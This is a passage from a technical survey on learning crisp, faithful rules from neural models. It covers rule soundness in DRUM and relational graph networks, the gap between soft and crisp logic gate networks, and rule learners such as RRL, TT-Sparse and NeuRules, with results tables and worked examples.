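| FB15K-237 V1 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.9 |
| FB15K-237 V2 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 56.7 |
| FB15K-237 V3 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 54.3 |
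| FB15K-237 V4 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
| NELL-995 V1 | 31.9 | 81.4 | 85.4 |
| NELL-995 V2 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| NELL-995 V3 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR V1 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| WN18RR V2 | 61.8 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| WN18RR V3 | 33.1 | 37.3 | 43.4 |
| WN18RR V4 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 72.9 |
| Family | 93.1 | 90.1 | 89.4 |

The loss in performance from requiring a faithful program varies a lot between benchmarks. MMDRUM scored within two points of DRUM on all four FB15K-237 benchmarks and on three of the four NELL-995 benchmarks, and it scored higher than DRUM on Family. On WN18RR it scored between 6 and 14 points lower.

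The loss on WN18RR V2 came from false predictions. All of DRUM's predictions there were right, compared with 57.3% of MMDRUM's, although MMDRUM found slightly more of the true facts. Perhaps DRUM could leave out a fact when only one weak rule supported it, whereas MMDRUM had to either keep or discard each rule. On NELL-995 V1, by contrast, MMDRUM made no false predictions but found only 19% of the true facts, compared with 76% for DRUM. Wang and colleagues chose each model's threshold β on validation data, so an unlucky choice may explain part of this large difference.

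SMDRUM's extra freedom doesn't always produce useful rules. Under one of its top rules for the Family dataset, X is Y's sister if X is the sister of a sister of Y and the sister of someone whose brother is Y. Wang and colleagues consider many such combinations irrelevant and take them as a sign of overfitting. MMDRUM's better score on that dataset is consistent with this interpretation.

### Graph networks with negative weights

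The soundness proof for Neural-LP depends on having no negative weights. Graph neural networks, which many researchers use to complete knowledge graphs, usually don't have this restriction. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies a popular type called R-GCN, which gives each node a list of numbers and updates them in layers by adding up weighted numbers from the node's neighbours. If some of the weights are negative, a new fact can lower a score and remove a prediction, whereas adding facts never removes a conclusion drawn from Datalog rules without "not".

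Morris and colleagues give a test that can prove that no Datalog rule is sound for a particular output of the network. The test checks whether some pattern of extra neighbours lowers the output further each time it is repeated. If such a pattern exists, then for any rule for that output, one can build a dataset on which the rule applies and add copies of the pattern until the score falls below the network's threshold. The rule still derives the fact, but the network no longer predicts it, so the rule is unsound.

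They trained two-layer R-GCNs on several datasets, with ten random starts per dataset. Some of the datasets should have been ideal for learning rules, because most of the facts to be predicted followed from simple rules such as "if R(X, Y) then S(X, Y)". On one of these, the networks reached an average accuracy of 99.66%. Yet the test found a suitable pattern for every output of every network trained in the standard way, so none of those networks had any sound rules.

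This result rules out a guarantee for every dataset. It doesn't mean that the networks and the simple rules often disagreed on the test data, as the counterexamples may need many unusual facts that would never occur together in practice. Morris and colleagues suggest studying weaker definitions of soundness in future.

They also tried setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. Adding facts can then never lower a score, so a rule can be checked with a finite number of tests. Each test gives the network only the facts in the rule's body, and there is one test for each way the rule's variables could refer to the same or different objects. If the network predicts the rule's conclusion in every test, it will also do so on any dataset that contains those facts, so the rule is sound.

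On the dataset where the standard networks had reached 99.66%, the restricted networks reached 99.67%, and 98% of the rules used to create the data were sound for them. They did much worse on data that also contained rules with a "not", such as "T(X, Y) if R(X, Y) and not S(Y, Z)". Morris and colleagues tried a compromise that sets the smallest weights to zero until new facts can no longer lower a chosen share of the outputs. The table gives the results on one of these mixed datasets, where the last column covers only the rules without "not":

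| Training | Accuracy | Rules used to create the data that were sound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs protected | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% protected | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% protected | 69.6% | 30% |
| All negative weights set to zero | 66.9% | 52% |

Removing negative weights makes sound rules possible, but the network can still count because it sums over its neighbours. Morris and colleagues summarize earlier results on graph networks without negative weights, and the pattern is the same as for DRUM. A network that takes a maximum over neighbours can have a faithful program in ordinary Datalog. If it can also take a sum, the rules need inequalities.

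## Logic gate networks: the gap in models with very many gates

Many of Neural-LP's predictions depended on small contributions that the extracted rules left out. Logic gate networks can also lose small contributions, and they have far more of them because a network may contain millions of neurons. Nobody would read a circuit that large as a list of rules, but the crisp circuit runs on the chip and makes all the decisions, and it is the version a formal verification tool would analyse.

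### From sixteen gates to one

Each neuron takes two inputs from the layer before it. In the basic design the wiring is random and fixed, so a neuron learns only which gate to apply to its inputs. Two binary inputs have four combinations, and a gate returns 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true), gates that pass one input through unchanged, and gates that always return the same answer.

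The soft model gives every gate a formula that accepts values between 0 and 1, such as a × b for AND and a + b − 2ab for XOR. In each neuron, a softmax turns 16 learned numbers into weights, one per gate, and the neuron outputs the weighted average of the gates' results. Discretization keeps only the gate with the largest weight in each neuron. The last layer has one group of neurons for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total.

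Suppose a neuron has shares of 0.4 for AND, 0.3 for OR and 0.3 for XOR:

| a | b | AND | OR | XOR | Soft output | Output after argmax selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Argmax selection picks AND, although the soft outputs would round to OR. Shares of 0.6 for OR, 0.1 for AND and 0.3 for "always 0" give the same soft outputs, but argmax then picks OR. The crisp gate therefore depends on how training divided the weight, as well as on what the soft neuron computes. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) traces discretization errors and the difficulty of training deep networks to this way of describing a neuron. It proposes a description a quarter of the size, which would be four numbers, one for each row of the table.

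### Selection and computation

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, splits the accuracy gap into two parts by testing a network in three versions:

1. The soft model as trained, with a mixture of gates in every neuron.
2. The network with only the argmax gates, still computed with the soft formulas.
3. The crisp network, which rounds its inputs and uses ordinary Boolean gates.

The *selection gap* is the accuracy of version 1 minus that of version 2. The *computation gap* is the accuracy of version 2 minus that of version 3.

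The computation gap is zero if the network's inputs are all exactly 0 or 1. On such inputs, the soft formula for each gate gives the same result as the Boolean gate, so the first layer of version 2 outputs only zeros and ones. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to it and every later layer. Versions 2 and 3 therefore agree on every such input, which is a stronger result than equal accuracy.

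An undecided neuron in version 1 can output 0.6 even when its inputs are crisp, so soft values still pass between neurons. Any resulting error counts towards the selection gap, because the computation gap compares two networks whose gates are already selected.

With continuous inputs, the computation gap can be large. If both inputs to a gate are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the soft and Boolean outputs differ by 0.25 on average for a gate that passes on or negates one input, and by 0.22 for AND and OR. Kim gives 0.17 for XOR, but the formula gives 0.375. The gap was small on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because 91% of its pixels are almost black or almost white. Networks with no selection gap lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on it.

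Kim describes the computation gap as unavoidable for continuous inputs, but making the inputs binary before training avoids it. For colour photographs, Kim replaced each brightness value with 31 yes-or-no inputs, one for each brightness level. Inputs can't be made binary beforehand when another neural network supplies them as soft values during training. In Bizzaro and Daniele's tic-tac-toe experiment, the logic gate network that did so badly after discretization received soft values from an image network, so both parts of the gap may have contributed.

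### Networks with undecided gates

Yousefi and colleagues trained logic gate networks on several image datasets. These results are averages over five runs, using networks with six layers of 64,000 neurons. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and the other datasets contain black-and-white images of characters or clothing.

| Dataset | Soft model | Crisp network | Accuracy gap (points) | Possible disagreement rate |
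|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.33% | 98.16% | 0.17 | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| KMNIST | 97.14% | 97.00% | 0.14 | 0.1% to 5.9% |
| EMNIST letters | 91.43% | 91.04% | 0.38 | 0.4% to 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.37% | 90.00% | 0.36 | 0.4% to 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.04% | 50.72% | 1.31 | 1.3% to 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.86% | 23.10% | 0.76 | 0.8% to 100% |

Yousefi and colleagues, Kim, and the other papers on logic gate networks discussed here report only accuracies. The rate at which the soft and crisp networks disagree is at least the gap between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. The last column gives these limits. On MNIST the two networks must agree on at least 96.5% of the test images. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies are consistent with almost any rate of agreement.

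The soft and crisp versions both scored 100.0% on the CIFAR-10 training images, so they disagreed on at most about 0.1% of those images. Their accuracy on new images still differed by 1.31 points. Comparing the two versions on the training data would not have revealed this difference.

The main experiments used a larger network for CIFAR-10, with about three million neurons in 12 layers of 256,000 each. Yousefi and colleagues put the loss from discretization at about 3%. When they compared networks of 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers, the deeper ones had larger gaps, which also peaked later in training and took longer to shrink.

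They then measured how far each neuron had settled on one gate, using the entropy of its shares. The entropy is zero if one gate has all the weight, and averages about 2.27 in a randomly initialized network. They called a neuron "unused" if its entropy after training was still within or above the normal range for a new network. 49.81% of the neurons were unused, mostly in the early layers. "Undecided" describes them better, because each still becomes a gate in the circuit after discretization.

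The early layers probably settle slowly because they receive so little gradient. According to *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, the gradient in a newly initialized network shrinks to between 10% and 20% of its size at each gate it passes back through. Even at 20%, only about 0.00000002 of the original gradient remains after eleven layers.

A loss of 3% is surprisingly small for a network with half its gates undecided. Kim points out that errors in individual neurons can partly cancel. Each class score is the sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons, so some gates can switch from 1 to 0 and others from 0 to 1 without changing which class scores highest.

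### A crisp choice with a soft gradient

To reduce the gap, Yousefi and colleagues select a single gate in each neuron during training as well. A crisp choice has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so they use a *straight-through estimator*, which computes the network's output with the crisp gates and the gradient with the soft mixture. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add fresh random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the 16 learned numbers in each neuron.
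2. Use only the gate with the highest result, and pass its output to the next layer.
3. Compare the network's prediction with the correct class.
4. Work backwards through the network, using the slopes that each neuron would have if it had output the softmax mixture of its noisy numbers.

Without noise, the earlier neuron with shares of 0.4 for AND, 0.3 for OR and 0.3 for XOR uses AND, so it outputs 0 for inputs 1 and 0. The mixture would have output 0.6, so its slope is 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24 for AND, and 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12 each for OR and XOR. If a higher output would have reduced the error, training raises the numbers for OR and XOR and lowers the one for AND, even though only AND took part in the prediction. These slopes are approximate because they belong to a mixture that the network didn't use.

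The noise makes a neuron that has not settled on one gate use different gates on different passes. As in the Gödel trick, the chance of using a gate equals its softmax share, so a neuron with a share of 0.9 for OR still uses some other gate on one pass in ten. Training with noise can therefore leave a small selection gap, which shrinks as the shares settle. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses the estimator without noise, which removes the selection gap. It also applies the estimator to the wiring, so that each neuron learns which outputs of the previous layer to use.

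On the 12-layer network, combining noise with the straight-through estimator reduced the gap by 98% and left 0.00% of the neurons undecided. Each step took about 5% longer, but training matched the ordinary method's crisp accuracy in far fewer steps, so it was 4.5 times faster overall. Yousefi and colleagues also tried noise alone, keeping the soft mixture in the forward pass. They report that this affected both the gap and the speed of training, and that adding the estimator reduced the gap further but slowed training slightly.

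### Noise or crisp choices?

Yousefi and colleagues explain their result by the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If the learned weights sit at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, random noise pushes them up the steep sides, so the average loss is much higher than the loss at the bottom. In a wide valley, the same noise makes little difference. Training with noise should therefore favour wide valleys, where the loss also rises less when discretization changes the weights. Adding noise to the weights had already reduced a similar gap in the automated design of neural networks.

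For one neuron, they derive

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (π² / 12τ²) × tr(H)

Here τ is the temperature, and tr(H), the trace of the Hessian matrix, is the sum of the curvature in all 16 directions. The factor multiplying the trace is half the variance of the noise once the noise has been divided by τ. Curvature therefore has more influence at lower temperatures, and in their estimates, networks trained at lower temperatures do have a lower trace.

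The formula is least reliable where it predicts the largest effect. It leaves out terms that grow like 1/τ³, which is ten times as large as 1/τ² at a temperature of 0.1. Discretizing an undecided neuron also moves its weights a long way, so the shape of the loss near the trained weights may not be very informative. Kim adds that the formula describes a single layer that outputs a mixture, whereas the method uses many layers and outputs the result of one gate.

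Kim attributes the gap to *hedging*, where a mixture can reduce the training loss by blending several gates even if none works well alone. Argmax selection then removes the blend. If the forward pass uses one gate at a time, hedging is impossible, so training has to find gates that work on their own. To test this, Kim trained networks with and without noise, and with either a mixture or a single gate in the forward pass. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points for six-layer networks with binary inputs and a temperature of 2. The largest gap excludes the first fifth of training.

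| Forward pass | Noise | MNIST, largest | MNIST, final | CIFAR-10, largest | CIFAR-10, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | no | 24 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Mixture | yes | 40 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One gate | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One gate | yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The zeros in the third row are guaranteed because that method runs the same network in training and in use. On MNIST, adding noise to the mixtures made the gap larger, which supports Kim's view that noise alone doesn't help. But on CIFAR-10, it reduced the largest gap from 9 points to 0.4, so noise may well have helped in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yousefi and colleagues too. The MNIST difference between the two noisy methods is large but not statistically significant (p = 0.09), with only three runs for each setting.

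Kim found that training with noise and single gates broke down at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.05, accuracy on MNIST was about 50% instead of 98%. Kim attributes this to the gradient concentrating on whichever gate the noise picked, so that a bad early choice reinforces itself. Yousefi and colleagues used the same method and temperature without a collapse. Their CIFAR-10 network ended at 56.4%, only slightly below the best result of 57.5%. But it took 602,000 steps to come within 1% of its own best accuracy, whereas Kim stopped after 50,000 or 60,000 steps. Kim's learning rate for CIFAR-10 was also five times as high. The collapse may therefore depend on the number of training steps and the learning rate.

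Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts at a high temperature and lowers it as the neurons settle. In these methods, the temperature affects only the gradient, since dividing all 16 numbers by the same amount doesn't change which is largest. With CAGE, accuracy varied by at most 0.6 points across Kim's settings, compared with up to 47 points for training with noise and single gates at fixed temperatures.

### When mixtures lose almost nothing

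Networks trained with mixtures can also end with almost no gap. This happened in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* with 15 layers of learned gates. In Kim's experiments at a temperature of 1 (the ordinary softmax), the final gap was 0.0 points on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with binary inputs. On MNIST, between 75% and 96% of the neurons in each layer had more than 90% of their weight on a single gate.

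Training for more steps doesn't fully explain the difference. Kim trained six-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 60,000 steps. At the speed Yousefi and colleagues report, their 12-layer network completed about 1.4 million steps in 48 hours of training, and it was still improving when they stopped. Kim also shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of steps a neuron needs to settle is proportional to the temperature divided by the learning rate. Kim used a higher learning rate, which should have let the neurons settle in about a fifth as many steps if they received the same gradient.

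Depth reduces the gradient that reaches the early layers, but the starting weights can compensate. The convolutional networks use *residual initialization*, which gives about 90% of each neuron's weight to the gate that passes on its first input. Signals and gradients can then travel through many layers, and neurons begin close to a crisp choice instead of spreading their weight over 16 gates. This probably explains why a network with 15 learned layers had little trouble and one with 12 had more, though the two also differ in their wiring and training. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) combines a similar initialization with the straight-through estimator in networks of 100 layers.

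A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate crisp network. In Kim's six-layer CIFAR-10 experiments, training with single gates and no noise, using the straight-through estimator, removed the gap. The best crisp network across temperatures reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for training with mixtures.

### The best crisp network

*Neural architecture search* faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It automates the design of a neural network by choosing an operation for each position. One well-known method, DARTS, trains a softmax mixture of the candidate operations and then keeps the one with the largest weight. These searches typically cover up to 10¹⁸ possible designs, compared with about 10 to the power of 3.7 million for the 12-layer logic gate network. The chosen operations usually have weights, so engineers can retrain the network after discretization to recover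 lost accuracy, which isn't possible with logic gates because they have no weights.

Research on architecture search also found that the weight of an operation need not reflect how much it contributes to the result. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, asks whether logic gate networks have this problem too. The accuracy gap compares the crisp network with the soft model it came from, but one can also compare it with the best possible crisp network of the same design. Gerlach measures each network by its *risk*, which is its average loss on all the data it might meet, and divides the excess risk of the crisp network into three parts:

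- *Training gap*: the risk of the trained soft model minus that of the best possible soft model.
- *Relaxation gap*: the risk of the best soft model minus that of the best crisp network. This is never positive, because every crisp network is also a soft model with all its weight on single gates.
- *Discretization gap*: the risk of the argmax network minus that of the trained soft model.

Suppose the best soft model has a risk of 0.20, the best crisp network 0.25, the trained soft model 0.30 and its argmax network 0.32. The three parts are then 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02. They add up to 0.07, the difference in risk between the argmax network and the best crisp network. Removing the discretization gap of 0.02 would still leave a difference of 0.05.

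### Confident gates that give a bad network

Kim shows that when a gate has share p of a neuron's weight, selecting that gate by argmax changes the neuron's output by at most 1 − p times the largest difference between that gate's output and any other's. With a share of 0.99, the output changes by no more than 0.01. Gerlach proves that having nearly all the weight on one gate in every neuron still doesn't guarantee that argmax selection works well for the whole network, even if the soft model is the best one possible.

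The proof uses a network that sums the outputs of many neurons and ignores its inputs. Suppose it has 1,000 neurons, each with 99% of its weight on the gate "always 0" and 1% on "always 1". The network's prediction is 0.064 times this sum, and the true answer is 1 in 64% of cases and 0 in the rest.

1. Each soft neuron outputs 0.01, so the sum is 10 and the prediction is 0.64. This is the best possible prediction under squared error.
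2. Argmax selection gives every neuron the gate "always 0", so the sum and the prediction both drop to 0. The average squared error rises by 0.64², or about 0.41.
3. A crisp network with "always 1" in exactly ten neurons would also predict 0.64, so a perfect crisp network exists.
4. With 100,000 neurons, each would need only 0.01% of its weight on "always 1" to produce the same sum. The neurons can therefore be as close to certain as one likes, and argmax selection does equally badly.

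The example is extreme because all the leftover weights shift the output in the same direction, whereas in a trained image classifier they probably often cancel. Testing both the soft and crisp networks would also reveal the problem immediately, since the whole excess comes from the discretization gap. The theorem shows that the confidence of a crisp network's neurons is not enough on its own to certify the network.

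### Predicting what one gate will do

Gerlach also tested how well confidence predicts the effect of discretization in two kinds of trained convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Compact and TreeLogicNet. Gerlach fixed one neuron at a time to its argmax gate, left the rest of the network soft, and measured the change in loss. If undecided neurons cause the damage, fixing those with high entropy should have increased the loss most.

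Entropy correlated only weakly with the change in loss, with rank correlations from 0.02 to 0.45 across layers, where 1 would mean that both put the neurons in the same order. A forecast based on the gradient did much better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.99. It multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output by the change in output that the argmax gate would cause, then averages over the data. Training already computes the slope, so the forecast needs no extra runs of the network. Unlike entropy, the forecast accounts for whether the competing gates differ on the inputs that actually occur and whether later layers use the neuron's output.

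Gerlach next tried choosing the gate with the best forecast instead of the one with the largest weight. In several layers, the gates with the best forecasts tended to increase the loss most. A slope describes only small changes, and these gates usually changed the neuron's output a great deal. Their median squared change was 0.42, compared with 0.0000029 for argmax gates. Choosing only gates that caused small changes seemed to beat argmax selection, but the advantage disappeared when Gerlach chose the gates on one half of the validation data and tested them on the other.

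A more thorough method would fix the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it would try all 16 gates, average the loss over random choices for the neurons still undecided, and keep the gate with the lowest average. Gerlach proves that the resulting network is at least as good as the average network drawn at random from the learned shares. But the number of combinations to average over grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so running the method exactly on a large network is infeasible.

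### Freezing gates during training

*TaskFreeze*, Gerlach's practical method, uses the forecast only to decide when to discretize a neuron. After an initial period of soft training, it checks every neuron every 1,000 steps. If the smoothed forecast predicts at three checks in a row that the argmax gate would lower the loss, the method fixes that gate permanently. The remaining soft neurons keep training and can adapt to it.

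Gerlach compared TaskFreeze with several alternatives. The table gives the accuracy of the final crisp networks on CIFAR-10. Compact-M is a larger version of Compact-S, and both kept relearning their wiring throughout training.

| When the gates become crisp | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| Neuron by neuron, once entropy is steady | 64.11% | 68.47% | 59.97% |
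| Layer by layer, once entropy is steady | 64.10% | 67.67% | 60.63% |
| Neuron by neuron, by forecast (TaskFreeze) | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| All at once, partway through training | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |
| In the forward pass only (CAGE) | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% |

TaskFreeze gained about 1.5 points over discretizing at the end, and it beat the neuron-by-neuron entropy rule on all three networks. But fixing every gate at once, without a forecast, worked about as well. Gerlach concludes that using discrete gates during training matters more than the order in which they become discrete. The entropy rules' results also depended on other settings. For example, when Compact-S stopped relearning its wiring once freezing began, the layer-by-layer rule reached 65.99%, close to TaskFreeze.

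CAGE also uses crisp gates in the forward pass, but training can still change which gate each neuron uses. On Compact-S, it scored 1.3 points lower than discretizing after training, and on the other two networks it scored less than 1 point higher. Freezing all the gates at once gave a more accurate network than CAGE on all three, so a crisp forward pass during training doesn't guarantee the most accurate crisp network.

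## Training with the crisp rules in the forward pass

A logic gate network trained with the straight-through estimator computes with crisp gates during training, so training improves the same network that will run on the chip. Some methods that learn readable rules apply this idea to tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements and categories, such as a patient's test results. RRL and TT-Sparse use crisp rules at every training step, so nothing needs to be discretized afterwards. NeuRules, R2N and ANDRE train soft rules and push them towards crisp ones, so the final rules can still differ from the trained model.

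### Gradient grafting

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; not the group that studied DRUM) introduced the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). Its first layer compares each measurement with fixed, randomly chosen bounds to produce yes-or-no conditions such as "age above 36". The logical layers combine these conditions with AND and OR nodes. The last layer gives each rule a weight for every class, adds up the weights of the rules that hold, and predicts the class with the highest total.

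RRL has two copies of the logical layers, which share the same learned weights between 0 and 1. The discrete copy rounds each weight at 0.5, so a condition is either in a rule or not. The continuous copy uses the weights as they are, with smooth formulas for AND and OR. Only the discrete copy makes predictions, during and after training.

In *gradient grafting*, each training step works as follows:

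1. Run both copies on some training examples.
2. Compute the loss from the discrete copy's output, and find how fast the loss changes with that output.
3. Find how fast the continuous copy's output changes with each weight.
4. Multiply the two rates and adjust the weights accordingly.

As a formula, with ȳ for the discrete output, ŷ for the continuous output and η for the learning rate:

new θ = θ − η × ∂L(ȳ)/∂ȳ × ∂ŷ/∂θ

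Suppose the footpath in another town is slippery whenever there is ice, rain or leaves. A single OR node has weights of 0.7 for ice and 0.4 each for rain and leaves, so the discrete rule is "slippery if ice". On a path with rain and leaves but no ice, the discrete copy outputs 0, which is wrong. The continuous copy outputs 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is above 0.5 and therefore correct.

With squared error, the loss has a slope of −2 at the discrete output and −0.72 at the continuous one. The continuous output rises with the rain weight at a rate of 0.6. Grafting multiplies the discrete slope by this rate to get a gradient of −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the rain weight to 0.52. The leaves weight rises by the same amount, and both conditions join the rule. Ordinary soft training would raise the two weights only to 0.44. After the grafting step, the discrete copy gives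 the correct output for this path, so its loss is zero and the weights stop moving. The continuous copy still outputs only 0.77, because grafting does not train it to be accurate itself.

Wang and colleagues argue that the straight-through estimator doesn't suit RRL, because slopes taken at rounded weights usually contain no useful information. For instance, an AND node might include two false conditions on a training example where the node should be true. Removing just one of them would leave the AND false, so at the rounded weights the slope is zero for both. If the learned weights are both 0.6, the continuous copy has a slope of −0.4 for each, and training can lower both weights. Logic gate networks avoid this problem because their backward pass still uses a soft mixture of gates.

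### Grafting layer by layer

In deeper models, the gap between the continuous and discrete copies grows, because each continuous layer differs a little from its discrete counterpart and passes that difference on to the next layer. The continuous copy's gradients then become a poor guide for improving the discrete copy. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, instead feeds each continuous layer the output of the previous discrete layer. It then grafts the gradient at every layer so that it can still reach all the weights. The original method did not converge well with four logical layers. With the layer-by-layer version, models with three logical layers reached a lower training loss than shallower ones on both datasets tested.

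Wang and colleagues also compared grafting with three other training methods on six datasets. The first, the straight-through estimator, did not converge. The second, ProxQuant, trains the continuous model with a penalty that draws its weights towards discrete values. The third, random binarization, rounds randomly chosen weights during training so that the discrete and continuous models behave alike. Neither ProxQuant nor random binarization converged well, whereas grafting reduced the loss faster and more steadily on every dataset. The comparison covers only training loss, so it doesn't show how accurate the other methods' rules would have been on new data. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each competing method, and used a smaller model when a method couldn't train the full-sized one.

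The table compares RRL's macro F1 scores, in percent, with those of three other systems. Concept Rule Sets are crisp rules extracted from a network trained with random binarization. C4.5 is a standard decision-tree learner, and XGBoost can combine hundreds of trees, which makes it accurate but hard to read.

| Dataset | Original features | RRL | Concept Rule Sets | C4.5 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
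| Adult | 14 | 80.42 | 80.95 | 77.77 | 80.64 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 100.0 | 99.77 | 91.70 | 99.89 |
| Chess | 6 | 89.73 | 80.21 | 79.90 | 90.04 |
| Dota 2 | 116 | 60.08 | 56.31 | 52.08 | 58.53 |
| Activity | 561 | 98.96 | 5.05 | 94.24 | 99.38 |
| Fashion | 784 | 89.64 | 66.92 | 80.49 | 89.82 |
| Facebook | 4,714 | 90.11 | 11.38 | 80.76 | 88.90 |

RRL had the best average rank of 15 models across all 14 datasets. Concept Rule Sets did well on small datasets but very poorly on some of the large ones. Wang and colleagues warn that rules extracted from a large network of this kind can behave quite differently from the network. But they attribute the poor results to the network's formulas for AND and OR as well as its training method, so discretization may not be the only cause.

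Those formulas multiply the conditions together, so with hundreds of conditions the product and its slopes almost vanish. An AND of 100 conditions at 0.9 comes to 0.00003. In the 2021 version of RRL, the continuous copy converts this product v to 1/(1 − ln v), which gives 0.087. A value that low would cause a discretization error in an ordinary soft model, but RRL uses the formula only to get a usable slope.

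### What is crisp in RRL

RRL's rules are crisp, but the weights in its last layer are not. The prediction is a weighted vote, as it was for GLIDR's extracted rules. Wang and colleagues show a complete model with six rules that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease, with an F1 score of 0.87. These are two of its rules, along with the constant that the model always adds:

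| Rule | Weight for "no Alzheimer's" | Weight for "Alzheimer's" |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid scan value above 1.222 and entorhinal cortex volume at most 3,874 | −0.24 | 0.80 |
| Glucose scan value above 1.24 and hippocampus volume above 5,900 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Always | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If only the second rule holds, the totals are 0.44 against 0.07, and the model predicts no Alzheimer's. If both rules hold, the totals are 0.20 against 0.87, and it predicts Alzheimer's. A doctor who reads the second rule as "these patients are safe" would be wrong about a patient who meets both rules.

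Less restricted models contain many rules with small weights, which slightly adjust the totals. Wang and colleagues suggest reading the heavily weighted rules first. A reader who stops early has in effect pruned the model, and the rules they have read can disagree with the full model, just as pruned soft rules can.

### Exact rules from small truth tables

*TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) also keeps a weighted sum at the end, but limits each rule to a few inputs. Every node has a score for each available input and uses only the k inputs with the highest scores. It adds their weighted values and a bias, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

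With yes-or-no inputs, such a node has only 2ᵏ possible input combinations, so one can try them all and write down the truth table. Quine–McCluskey minimization, a standard procedure, then turns the table into a short formula. For the neural DNF node with weights 5, 2 and 2, it would give "x₁ AND x₂, or x₁ AND x₃", as disentangling did. The formula is exact whatever the node's form, because the table records the node's output for every possible input. However, k has to stay small, because the table grows from 32 rows with five inputs to over a million with 20.

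Choosing the top k inputs is a discrete step, so Soegeng and colleagues use a straight-through estimator with a soft version of the choice in the backward pass. Input i gets the share

πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, sᵢ is the input's score, τ is the temperature, and c is the number that makes the shares add up to k. With k at 2, a temperature of 1 and the original footpath learner's numbers as scores (0.80 for ice, 0.55 for rain, 0 for leaves), the shares are about 0.74, 0.69 and 0.56. The forward pass uses ice and rain and ignores leaves completely. In the backward pass leaves still has a share, so its score can rise until it replaces one of the other two.

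Soegeng and colleagues report that this gradient has zero variance, whereas the gradient from a rival method that adds random noise has high variance. Zero variance means that repeating the calculation gives the same gradient, but that gradient is still biased, as are gradients in logic gate networks trained with the straight-through estimator.

After training, TT-Sparse removes connections with small weights and retrains the rest. The extracted formulas match the pruned model exactly, but the pruned model can differ from the one before pruning.

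According to Soegeng and colleagues, a truth-table node can represent any Boolean function of its inputs. A node that thresholds one weighted sum can't compute XOR, for example, although several such nodes together can. One of the researchers' models predicts heart disease with a rule complexity of 15. They say user studies suggest that people stop understanding rule sets at a complexity of 50. The model's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 91%. They also report that TT-Sparse combined accuracy and simplicity better than other rule learners across 28 datasets. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that uses TT-Sparse commercially, so independent tests would be valuable.

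### Cooling soft rules until they are almost crisp

Kusters, Kim and colleagues take the opposite view of the straight-through estimator in *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022), where they call non-zero gradients in the forward pass itself essential for robust training. Their system, R2N, therefore starts with soft rules and lowers the temperature until the rules are nearly crisp. NeuRules, from Xu, Walter and Vreeken's *Neural Rule Lists*, does the same.

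NeuRules learns a *rule list*, which a reader goes through from the top, applying the first rule whose conditions all hold. It has to learn the bounds in each condition, which conditions belong to each rule, and the order of the rules. The soft version of "x lies between a and b" is

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t))

where t is the temperature. Suppose the bounds are 0 and 0.5, and x is 0.52, just outside. The crisp condition is false. The soft one is 0.45 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.025 and 0.02 at 0.005. Lower temperatures confine the intermediate values to a narrower band around each bound, but the band disappears only at a temperature of zero.

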